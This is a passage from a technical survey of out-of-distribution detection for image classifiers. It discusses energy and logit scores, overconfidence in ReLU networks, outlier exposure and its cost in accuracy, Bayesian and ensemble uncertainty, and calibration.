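where $E(x)$ is the energy. For the first image this is −4.07 + 4, or −0.07. The overall size of the logits cancels in the sum. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

With a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD datasets, the energy score cut the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on the house-number and texture datasets.

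Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects the density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of ID images. But the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing its loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine how energy varies from image to image, and any link with density must come from the way networks happen to generalise.

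*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends the maximum logit for classifiers with many classes because the number of classes does not affect it. One advantage is that the largest logit stays at 4 for the last image in the table, where two classes fit equally well, while the largest probability falls by about half.

Newer scores use several logits at once. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues combine the largest logit with others selected for each network (*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, 2025). They report an FPR@95 on ImageNet-1K 6.73% lower than with the largest logit alone. Gains can be smaller under covariate shift. For example, LogitGap (*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025) lowered the FPR@95 of one existing method by 2.2% with one training image per class and by 1.2%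 with four.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the origin

The probability that an image is in-distribution and belongs to class $k$ is a product:

$$P(\text{ID},\, k \mid x) = P(\text{ID} \mid x)\; P(k \mid x, \text{ID}).$$

A classifier trained only on ID data estimates the second factor. OOD detection needs the first. The two can differ in either direction.

A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side, taken from the same source as the training data, might get logits of 4, 4 and 0 for cat, dog and a third class. Its softmax confidence is then below 50%, even though the photograph is in-distribution. A classifier meant to give a single label may be right to decline here, but flagging the photograph as OOD would be a false alarm.

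In the table, the maximum logit and the energy would both accept this photograph, but results from real networks are less clear. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify them. Their networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ID images. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from the unfamiliar categories of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

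The opposite error occurs when an unfamiliar object has a feature that the classifier uses to distinguish its classes. If a classifier separates cats from dogs mainly by pointed ears, it could confidently label an airplane with pointed tail fins a cat. The airplane doesn't have to resemble a cat in any other way, because softmax only compares the evidence for cats with the evidence for dogs.

Li and colleagues found such a case in the "striped" category of the Textures dataset. ImageNet classifiers were as confident about these images as about ID photographs, and every logit-based score they tried performed at about chance. This may be partly because stripes are good evidence for a zebra when the only alternatives are ImageNet's other categories. In a smaller experiment, they trained a LeNet-5 network to tell CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks and then gave it dogs. It labelled clear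 pictures of dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks.

*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) defends the maximum logit as a measure of how many ID attributes an image contains. This defence relies on OOD images containing fewer of these attributes than ID images. Striped textures are a counterexample if a single attribute can produce a large logit.

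These failures extend beyond a few odd categories. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or pre-trained in different ways, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD data. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for each of the other three scores. Better networks made fewer errors. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability accepted 77% of OOD images with ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. Using the maximum logit with that DINOv2 model reduced the rate to 45%.

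Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that softmax rarely gives a uniform output for OOD data. How useful label uncertainty is for detecting unfamiliar images depends on how often those images lack features that point to a particular label.

Some bad results also come from the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a near-OOD benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, because repairing a benchmark doesn't give a classifier the information it lacks about unfamiliar classes. *Position* (2026) also takes up Li and colleagues' argument that many methods wrongly treat uncertainty as a difference between distributions.

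### Confidence far from the data

Label uncertainty can fail even on inputs that are nothing like the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network approaches 100% confidence on such inputs.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the network's logits are a linear function plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$. The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$.

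1. The points $\alpha x$ lie on a ray from the origin. A ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one.
2. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. Each logit is therefore a straight line in $\alpha$.
3. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, one logit pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

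This happens for almost every $x$ if no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine ordinary training violating this condition.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5 times the distance $d$ from the point where the logits are equal. The confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-0.5d})$. The last two columns show the energy for two pairs of logits with this gap.

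| Distance $d$ | Confidence | Energy, logits $0.25d$ and $-0.25d$ | Energy, logits $-0.25d$ and $-0.75d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 88.1% | −1.13 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 99.3% | −2.51 | 2.49 |
| 20 | 99.995% | −5.00 | 5.00 |

If the training data lie within a distance of 4, confidence is higher for an input at a distance of 20 than for any training point. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, doesn't prevent this. If the constant is ten, the input has to be ten times as far away to reach the same confidence.

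Liu and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to use energy. Energy detects the distant input in the last column, but in the second-to-last column it makes the same input look more familiar than any training example. The theorem concerns only the gap between the logits, so it doesn't determine which of the two happens.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to a shift in a single feature. This matters for data such as medical records, where one value may be extreme while the rest are normal. For example, entering a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms makes it a thousand times too large. Ulmer and Cinà proved that maximum softmax probability, entropy and two measures of disagreement between several networks all approach fixed values as the feature grows, so beyond some point a more extreme value barely changes the score.

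Their result requires every logit to respond to the feature in the outermost region. This condition fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis, and about 6% of the points violated it in one of their plots of a toy dataset. Under a condition like Hein and colleagues', a fixed score from a single network indicates high confidence because all the probability goes to one class, but it may not when several networks disagree.

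### How far the theorem reaches

Bounded pixel values limit how far apart images can be. If the values run from 0 to 1, no two images of CIFAR-10's size are more than $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, apart. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, but they tested whether the effect also occurs in images. They multiplied random noise by a growing factor until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1, which pushes many pixels out of range. After they moved the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these noise images.

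The theorem also covers only some network designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within a layer for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Vision transformers normally use it, so the theorem can't explain why they accept striped textures. Confidence can still be high when the logits are bounded. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives 99.995% confidence. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers.

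Other classifiers do lose confidence with distance from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, one for each training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues proved this too, and called a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

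Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a ReLU network with a model of the data's density to guarantee low confidence far from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) obtained a similar guarantee from a classifier and a detector trained to work together. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that treating the weights as random variables also keeps confidence below 100% far from the data in two-class problems. However, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that this confidence may not fall to the ideal 50%.

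Rashid and colleagues' method, PreLoad, adds an extra class to an ordinary network. The extra class's logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights, so it eventually outgrows the ordinary logits, which are linear in the features. In the two-class example with logits $0.25d$ and $-0.25d$, suppose the extra logit is $0.02d^2-3$. The extra class's probability is then 3% at a distance of 10, 50% at 20, and almost 100% at 40.

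The guarantee holds in the limit, with no bound on how far away an input must be before it takes effect. In this example the classifier is still 96% confident at a distance of 10. Guarantees of this kind cover corrupted records and scaled noise, but not an image of a dog that the network represents as similar to a truck. For such OOD images, Rashid and colleagues also train the extra class on examples from outside the known classes.

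### Training with outside examples

Hein and colleagues had already tried the simplest kind of outside example, smoothed random noise. Their training method, ACET, searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the classifier is most confident, and penalises confidence there. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, ACET raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981 without increasing the test error. On CIFAR-100 images the AUROC went from 0.856 to 0.852, so training on noise apparently does little to help a network recognise that an object is unfamiliar.

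Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real photographs instead. Outlier exposure adds to the usual loss a penalty on a collection of outliers, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\Big].$$

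The penalty is smallest when all $K$ classes get the same probability. For an outlier with the logits 4, 1 and 0 it is 2.40, and for one with three equal logits it is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The researchers used $\lambda=0.5$ for images. Their outliers came from very large collections of web photographs, after they had removed the images that also appeared in the ID data. They tested on other OOD datasets and averaged the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability:

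| ID data | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.665 | 0.906 |

Liu and colleagues improved detection further by training the energy to be low on ID images and high on outliers. For CIFAR-10, this gave an average FPR@95 of 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

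The choice of outliers matters a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues found that noisy copies of training images did not help, because the network memorised the pattern of the noise. Images from a generator trained to produce outliers helped much less than real images. Variety mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers had an average AUPR of 78.5%. With 30 classes the average was 85.1%, and adding more classes hardly improved it.

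Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that test outliers need not resemble the training outliers. In their example, a house-number classifier detected icons better after training with natural photographs as outliers. But its AUROC on icons was already 0.964 before that training, so the test was easy. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from TIN-597, a collection of small photographs, detection improved on most datasets but not on handwritten digits.

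Even perfect training would not fully separate the two kinds of doubt. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the ID data and the training outliers. A flexible enough network minimises the loss by outputting

$$p_k(x)=(1-w)\,P(k\mid x,\text{ID})+\frac{w}{K},\qquad w=\frac{\lambda q(x)}{p(x)+\lambda q(x)}.$$

$w$ measures doubt that an image is ID, but the output combines this with doubt about the label. With ten classes, a familiar photograph that fits two of them equally well has $w=0$ and a confidence of 50%. An image with $w=0.5$ and an unmistakable label has a confidence of 55%, so judged by confidence it seems more familiar than the photograph. If outliers never overlap with ID images, $w$ is 1 for every outlier and confidence falls to 10%, which is why the method can work so well on outliers like those in training.

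### The cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 10 points under covariate shift. The shifted images were damaged CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of the same kinds of object from other collections. A good classifier should recognise these objects, but outlier exposure had trained this one to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images outside its training set.

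Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measured the same effect with added noise as the covariate shift. Their version of outlier exposure gave these results:

| ID data and training outliers | Accuracy on noisy ID images, before and after | FPR@95, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small ImageNet pictures | 87.4% → 72.6% | 42.0% → 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 87.4% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 11.6% |
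| CIFAR-100, small ImageNet pictures | 56.0% → 45.5% | 74.6% → 22.3% |
| ImageNet-200, the other 800 classes | 74.8% → 74.8% | 58.2% → 53.6% |

On ImageNet-200 there was almost no loss, but also little gain in detection. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at 96%, so someone who checked only the ordinary test set would not notice the damage. Li and colleagues, however, found a loss on ordinary test images too. Using a small penalty did not avoid the trade-off. In a separate test, the smallest penalty weight that Zhang and colleagues tried cut the FPR@95 from 35% to 8% but raised the error on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. With a weight a thousand times larger, the FPR@95 was 5.6% and the error was 18.5%.

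They also derived a lower bound on the classifier's loss on shifted images. The bound rises as the classifier's predictions on unfamiliar objects become more uniform, but it is informative only if networks of the given type can't treat shifted images and unfamiliar objects very differently. A high loss also doesn't imply low accuracy, because a classifier can be very unsure and still rank the right class highest. The measured drops are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

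This trade-off does not seem inevitable. Zhang and colleagues' own method has the network output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities. Parameters of 90 and 10 give the same predicted probabilities as parameters of 9 and 1, namely 90% and 10%, but the smaller parameters represent less certainty about those probabilities. Training reduces this certainty on outliers while keeping the predicted probabilities close to what they were. With CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet pictures, accuracy on noisy images was 88.0% and FPR@95 was 5.9%. The method still needs outliers for training.

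*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts, such as artefacts that make the task impossible, should lead to rejection, which would make lower confidence on those images desirable. This is a good reason to flag an image that nobody could classify, but it does not justify errors on mildly noisy photographs that the same network would otherwise classify correctly.

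### A class for everything else

A more direct approach is to label all the outliers as an extra "none of these" class, $K+1$, and train the classifier as usual. The ideal output for this class is the probability that an image is an outlier, which Bayes' rule gives from the densities $p$ and $q$ and which does not depend on label uncertainty. Here $q$ is the density of the training outliers, not of the OOD data met in use. The classifier therefore learns the best detector for those outliers, and its response to any others depends on how the network generalises.

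Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier of two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, whose extra class consisted of cups and skyscrapers. It worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class had only two kinds of outlier, and judging by the AUPR figures for 10 and 30 classes, a broader collection would probably do better, though no collection includes everything a self-driving car might encounter.

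The extra class has not clearly outperformed outlier exposure in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues found it less competitive, even though its ideal output is better defined.

Recent work has concentrated on the outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even carefully chosen collections may miss the fine distinctions that near-OOD detection needs, so it constructs artificial outliers from the features of ID images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that a detector can learn the covariate shift between two collections instead of the difference in their objects. For example, if all the ID photographs are sharp and all the outliers are slightly blurred, a network can minimise either loss by detecting blur. It would then accept a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal and reject a blurred photograph of a familiar one.

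## Uncertainty about the model: ensembles and Bayesian methods

Outliers help a classifier most when they resemble the OOD data it will meet, but such examples are rarely available. Another approach needs only ID data and compares the predictions of several models that fit those data about equally well. The hope is that the models will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### Splitting the entropy

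Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, so we can treat the weights as a random quantity $\Theta$. Averaging the predictions over these settings gives one set of class probabilities, whose entropy splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y\mid x,\Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

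Aleatoric uncertainty is the doubt about the label that would remain if we knew the right weights. A photograph too blurred to show whether it contains a cat or a dog has high aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information $I(Y;\Theta)$ measures epistemic uncertainty, which is the average amount by which learning the right weights would reduce our doubt about the label. It is zero if every setting of the weights gives the same probabilities.

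Here is the split for two networks that classify cats and dogs, in bits:

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the networks. The second row could be an in-distribution photograph of a cat beside a dog. Mutual information distinguishes the two rows even though total entropy does not, which is an improvement on the scores of a single network.

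The third row could be the airplane whose pointed tail fins look like a cat's ears. Both networks classify it as a cat, and the mutual information is almost zero. Their agreement shouldn't be surprising, since they learned the same task from the same images.

Mutual information can also miss disagreement that the softmax function hides. If one network gives logits of 5 and 0 and another gives 15 and 0, both are over 99% confident and the mutual information is about 0.003 bits, although their largest logits differ by 10. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) instead scores inputs by how much the largest logits disagree, and reports better detection than mutual information gives for one common kind of Bayesian network.

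### Where the models come from

The simplest way to get several models is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of copies of the same network trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training and prediction take more compute as the number of networks grows.

Bayesian methods start from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, and update it to a posterior:

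$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights searches for the peak of this posterior. Sampling from the whole posterior takes far more computation. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) needed several hours on eight GPUs even for small networks.

The Laplace approximation estimates the Bayesian posterior over a network's weights with relatively little computation. It places a Gaussian around the weights of an ordinary trained network, using the inverse of the loss function's curvature as the covariance. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because a small change in the weights would spoil the fit, and wide where the loss is flat. The last-layer version does this only for the output layer and leaves the features fixed.

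Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig timed these methods in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Predictions for a CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with a Laplace approximation of the last layer, and 151 seconds with an elaborate version covering all layers. But the last-layer version, like any score computed from the features, misses whatever the features fail to capture.

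### A cap on confidence far from the data

An ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% far from the training data. With a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, Kristiadi and colleagues approximate the confidence in a two-class problem as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}},\qquad z=\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}},$$

where $\phi$ holds the features, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the weights. The numerator is the ordinary logit, and $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is the variance of that logit. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to distance. The logit and its standard deviation then grow at the same rate, so $z$ levels off. They prove that its limit is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the weights in the direction where it is smallest.

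The earlier two-class example had a logit gap of 0.5 times the distance $d$. Suppose this factor is now an uncertain weight with mean 0.5.

| Distance $d$ | Weight known exactly | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.1% | 87.4% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 99.8% | 82.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.97% | 83.1% |

Confidence stays below 100% but still rises with distance, so even in the last column the farthest inputs look the most like ID data. This limit on confidence is enough for detection only if it is lower than the confidence on ID data, which can happen when distant inputs lie in directions where the weights are especially uncertain.

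The same researchers' *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* removes this weakness by adding infinitely many ReLU features, whose combined effect can be calculated with a formula. The variance of the logit then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so $z$ shrinks towards zero and confidence falls towards 50%.

In their experiments with more than two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues used the largest averaged probability as the score, with these AUROCs:

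| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise, multiplied by 2,000 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise, multiplied by 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | Noise, multiplied by 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 |

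The method mostly solves the problem it was designed for, but barely helps with real photographs. The exception is in the last row, where the digit classifier was still 99.9% confident on the noise, which shows that the cap can be too high. The noise results also benefited from tuning. A wider prior lowers confidence everywhere, including on ID data, and the researchers chose its width to give high confidence on ID images and low confidence on random noise.

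### The contraction argument

More ID data make the posterior narrower. If they reduced the standard deviation in the example from 0.5 to 0.1, confidence at a distance of 10 would rise from 82.1% to 98.6%. Li and colleagues turn this into an argument against using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection at all:

1. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right, given limited data.
2. As ID data accumulate without limit, the posterior contracts and the doubt vanishes.
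3. OOD inputs still exist, and they are as different from the training data as before.
4. A quantity that vanishes while OOD inputs remain cannot be measuring whether an input is OOD.

They illustrate the argument with a linear classifier that distinguishes airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K. They used a Laplace approximation for the classifier's weights and increased the amount of training data. As the posterior contracted, OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with fixed weights.

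Results from small datasets fit this pattern. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding ordinary scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images or fewer. They did not test whether the advantage disappears with more data.

The argument also applies to generative models. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, flag an image as OOD when several VAEs disagree about its likelihood. They concede in a footnote that perfect density models would all agree that an OOD input is unlikely, so their score depends on the models being imperfect.

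The second step is the weak one. In the experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, contraction was close to guaranteed because the features were fixed, a linear classifier on them has only about 1,500 weights, and ordinary images vary in most feature directions. Enough images should therefore determine nearly all the weights. A network that also learns its features is much more flexible, so data from one region may not determine its behavior in another.

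### When the data leave the function open

Whether a model remains uncertain outside its training data depends on which functions it allows. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a model with only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere. Enough data from any region would identify the right hypothesis and remove the uncertainty everywhere, as Li and colleagues assume.

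A Gaussian process can behave quite differently. It is a prior over functions, specified by a kernel $k(x,x')$ that gives the covariance between the function's values at two points. The table compares a straight line through the origin, $f(x)=wx$ with $w$ drawn from $N(0,1)$, with a Gaussian process whose kernel is $e^{-|x-x'|}$. It gives the variance of each function's value that remains after $n$ noisy observations at $x=1$, with a noise variance of 1.

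| Observations at $x=1$ | Either model, at $x=1$ | Straight line, at $x=4$ | Gaussian process, at $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1.45 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.998 |

The two models are equally certain where the data are, but at $x=4$ the line's uncertainty vanishes while the Gaussian process's hardly changes. Even unlimited data across the whole range up to $x=1$ would not make the Gaussian process much more certain there, because with this kernel the variance at a distance $r$ beyond the last data point never falls below $1-e^{-2r}$.

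Real images leave some of a network's weights undetermined in the same way. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so a first-layer weight attached to one of them is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of that weight. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, however many digits with black corners are in the training set. The result extends to any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training images.

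However, uncertain weights don't guarantee uncertain predictions. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections gives a network with different weights that computes the same function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that, for this reason, weights can remain uncertain even when unlimited data completely determine the function. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), which studies networks that process graphs, the weights even became more uncertain with more data while the predictions became less uncertain.

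Rügamer's analysis of networks with one hidden layer assumes that the inputs fill a region with some width in every direction. MNIST digits do not, because their corners are black, so a network trained on them can retain uncertainty in its weights that affects predictions on new images.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple counterexample to the second step. All training inputs are $x=0$, and their labels are fair coin flips. The label at $x=1$ equals a hidden bit $J$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Data at $x=0$ carries no information about $J$, so the mutual information between $J$ and the label at $x=1$ stays at 1 bit however much of this data is collected. A single observation at $x=1$ would reduce it to zero. If a small share $\eta$ of the training data came from $x=1$, removing the uncertainty would take on the order of $1/\eta$ examples.

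Young concludes that two standard ideas about epistemic uncertainty conflict. Researchers measure it by mutual information, but they define it as the uncertainty that more data would remove, usually meaning data from the same source. D'Angelo and Henning had already noticed that uncertainty outside the support may remain even with unlimited data, and wondered whether it should still be called epistemic.

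Li and colleagues' conclusion can hold without this premise. If Young's example were changed so that the label at $x=1$ is always 1, and the designer's prior included this fact, there would be no uncertainty about that label, even though the training distribution never produces $x=1$. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the label, so it can be zero for an OOD input.

### What the prior has to supply

Where the data leave the function open, the prior determines the uncertainty. For a Gaussian process, D'Angelo and Henning show when the result is useful. With the common RBF kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$, uncertainty starts out equal everywhere and falls only near training points. It then behaves roughly like a constant minus an estimate of the data's density, which makes it a reasonable OOD score. (Unlimited data throughout an interval would in theory fix even these functions everywhere,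 because they are extremely smooth, but with finite data the variance far away stays close to its prior value.)

Ordinary networks do not have this kind of prior. With a suitable prior over its weights, a network becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layers grow infinitely wide, which makes exact Bayesian inference possible. D'Angelo and Henning used this method to test ReLU networks on two-dimensional data. The networks fitted the data well, but their uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay. For example, when the data formed two concentric rings, uncertainty was not high in the empty space between them. Because the inference was exact, approximation error cannot explain this result. Networks of moderate width behaved similarly.

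The prior over weights matters as well as the architecture. In one example, the same network fitted the training data well with two different prior variances but gave very different uncertainties away from that data. A designer therefore can't use fit to the training data to choose a prior for detection.

An RBF kernel doesn't solve the problem for images. D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST into five tasks with two digits each and used 1,000 training images per task. RBF-like kernels had the best test accuracy but not the best OOD detection. A small length scale $\ell$ leaves some ordinary test digits outside the region of low uncertainty, and a large one includes unfamiliar images in it. No value avoids both errors, because some OOD images are closer to the training images in pixel distance than some test digits are. Distance-preserving networks also depend on a choice of which differences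 between images should count.

A prior that helps a model generalise can also remove the uncertainty a detector needs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty stayed low far beyond the data because it assumes the pattern continues. If the pattern continues, this low uncertainty is justified, even though the inputs are OOD.

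Bayesian neural networks can be less accurate than ordinarily trained ones under covariate shift, as Izmailov and colleagues found. Their Bayesian ResNet-20 beat an ordinarily trained one by more than 5 points on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. They trace such failures to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In the Bayesian network these weights stay random, so when a corruption changes pixel combinations that were constant in the training data, they multiply the change and pass it on to the next layer. Ordinary training pushes these weights to zero, so the network ignores the change.

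Their remedy, the EmpCov prior, gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. It improved accuracy on noisy images and brought the Bayesian networks close to deep ensembles, although on images with altered contrast they still did worse than ordinarily trained networks. The experiments measured accuracy rather than detection. The prior may well make detection worse, because the random responses it suppresses would also make the sampled networks disagree about a corrupted image.

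### What trained ensembles measure

Deep ensembles have no explicit prior, and their disagreement depends on how training handles what the data don't determine. Young tested this with a noisy version of the coin example, in which the right probability at $x=1$ is either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on $J$. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, as in the first row of the cats-and-dogs table. An ensemble's disagreement would match this if half its members predicted 0.9 and half predicted 0.1. But Young trained the networks on many versions of the problem with different values of $J$, so every network learned the safest single answer, 0.5. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits.

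Training an image classifier on one dataset is different, because no example rewards a cautious answer on unfamiliar inputs. Young's second result is closer to this case. It concerns linear models with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, and leaves the rest at their random starting values. If those values have variance $\alpha^2$, the ensemble's variance at a new input $x$ is

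$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ outside the span of the training inputs. Exact Bayesian inference with a prior variance of $\tau^2$ gives $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. Young objects that the ensemble is right only if $\alpha$ happens to equal $\tau$. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the size of the uncertainty. It doesn't matter for ranking inputs, because the two formulas differ by a constant factor and therefore give the same AUROC.

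The formula assumes no penalty on large weights. With the usual penalty, training shrinks the undetermined weights to zero in every member, so the members no longer disagree in those directions. Izmailov and colleagues say this is why deep ensembles stay more accurate than Bayesian networks when noise brightens the black border around a digit. Because every member ignores the border, the ensemble keeps its accuracy, but disagreement between members cannot be used to detect the change.

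## Calibration as the shift grows

Failing to notice a shift does little harm if the classifier stays calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated classifier correctly labels 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. If a classifier stayed calibrated under every covariate shift, users would have less reason to flag shifted images, because they could judge the risk of error from its confidence.

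AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, but calibration also depends on their values. Halving every confidence of a well-calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged but make the model underconfident.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ test images into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_s$, and average the gaps:

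$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big|.$$

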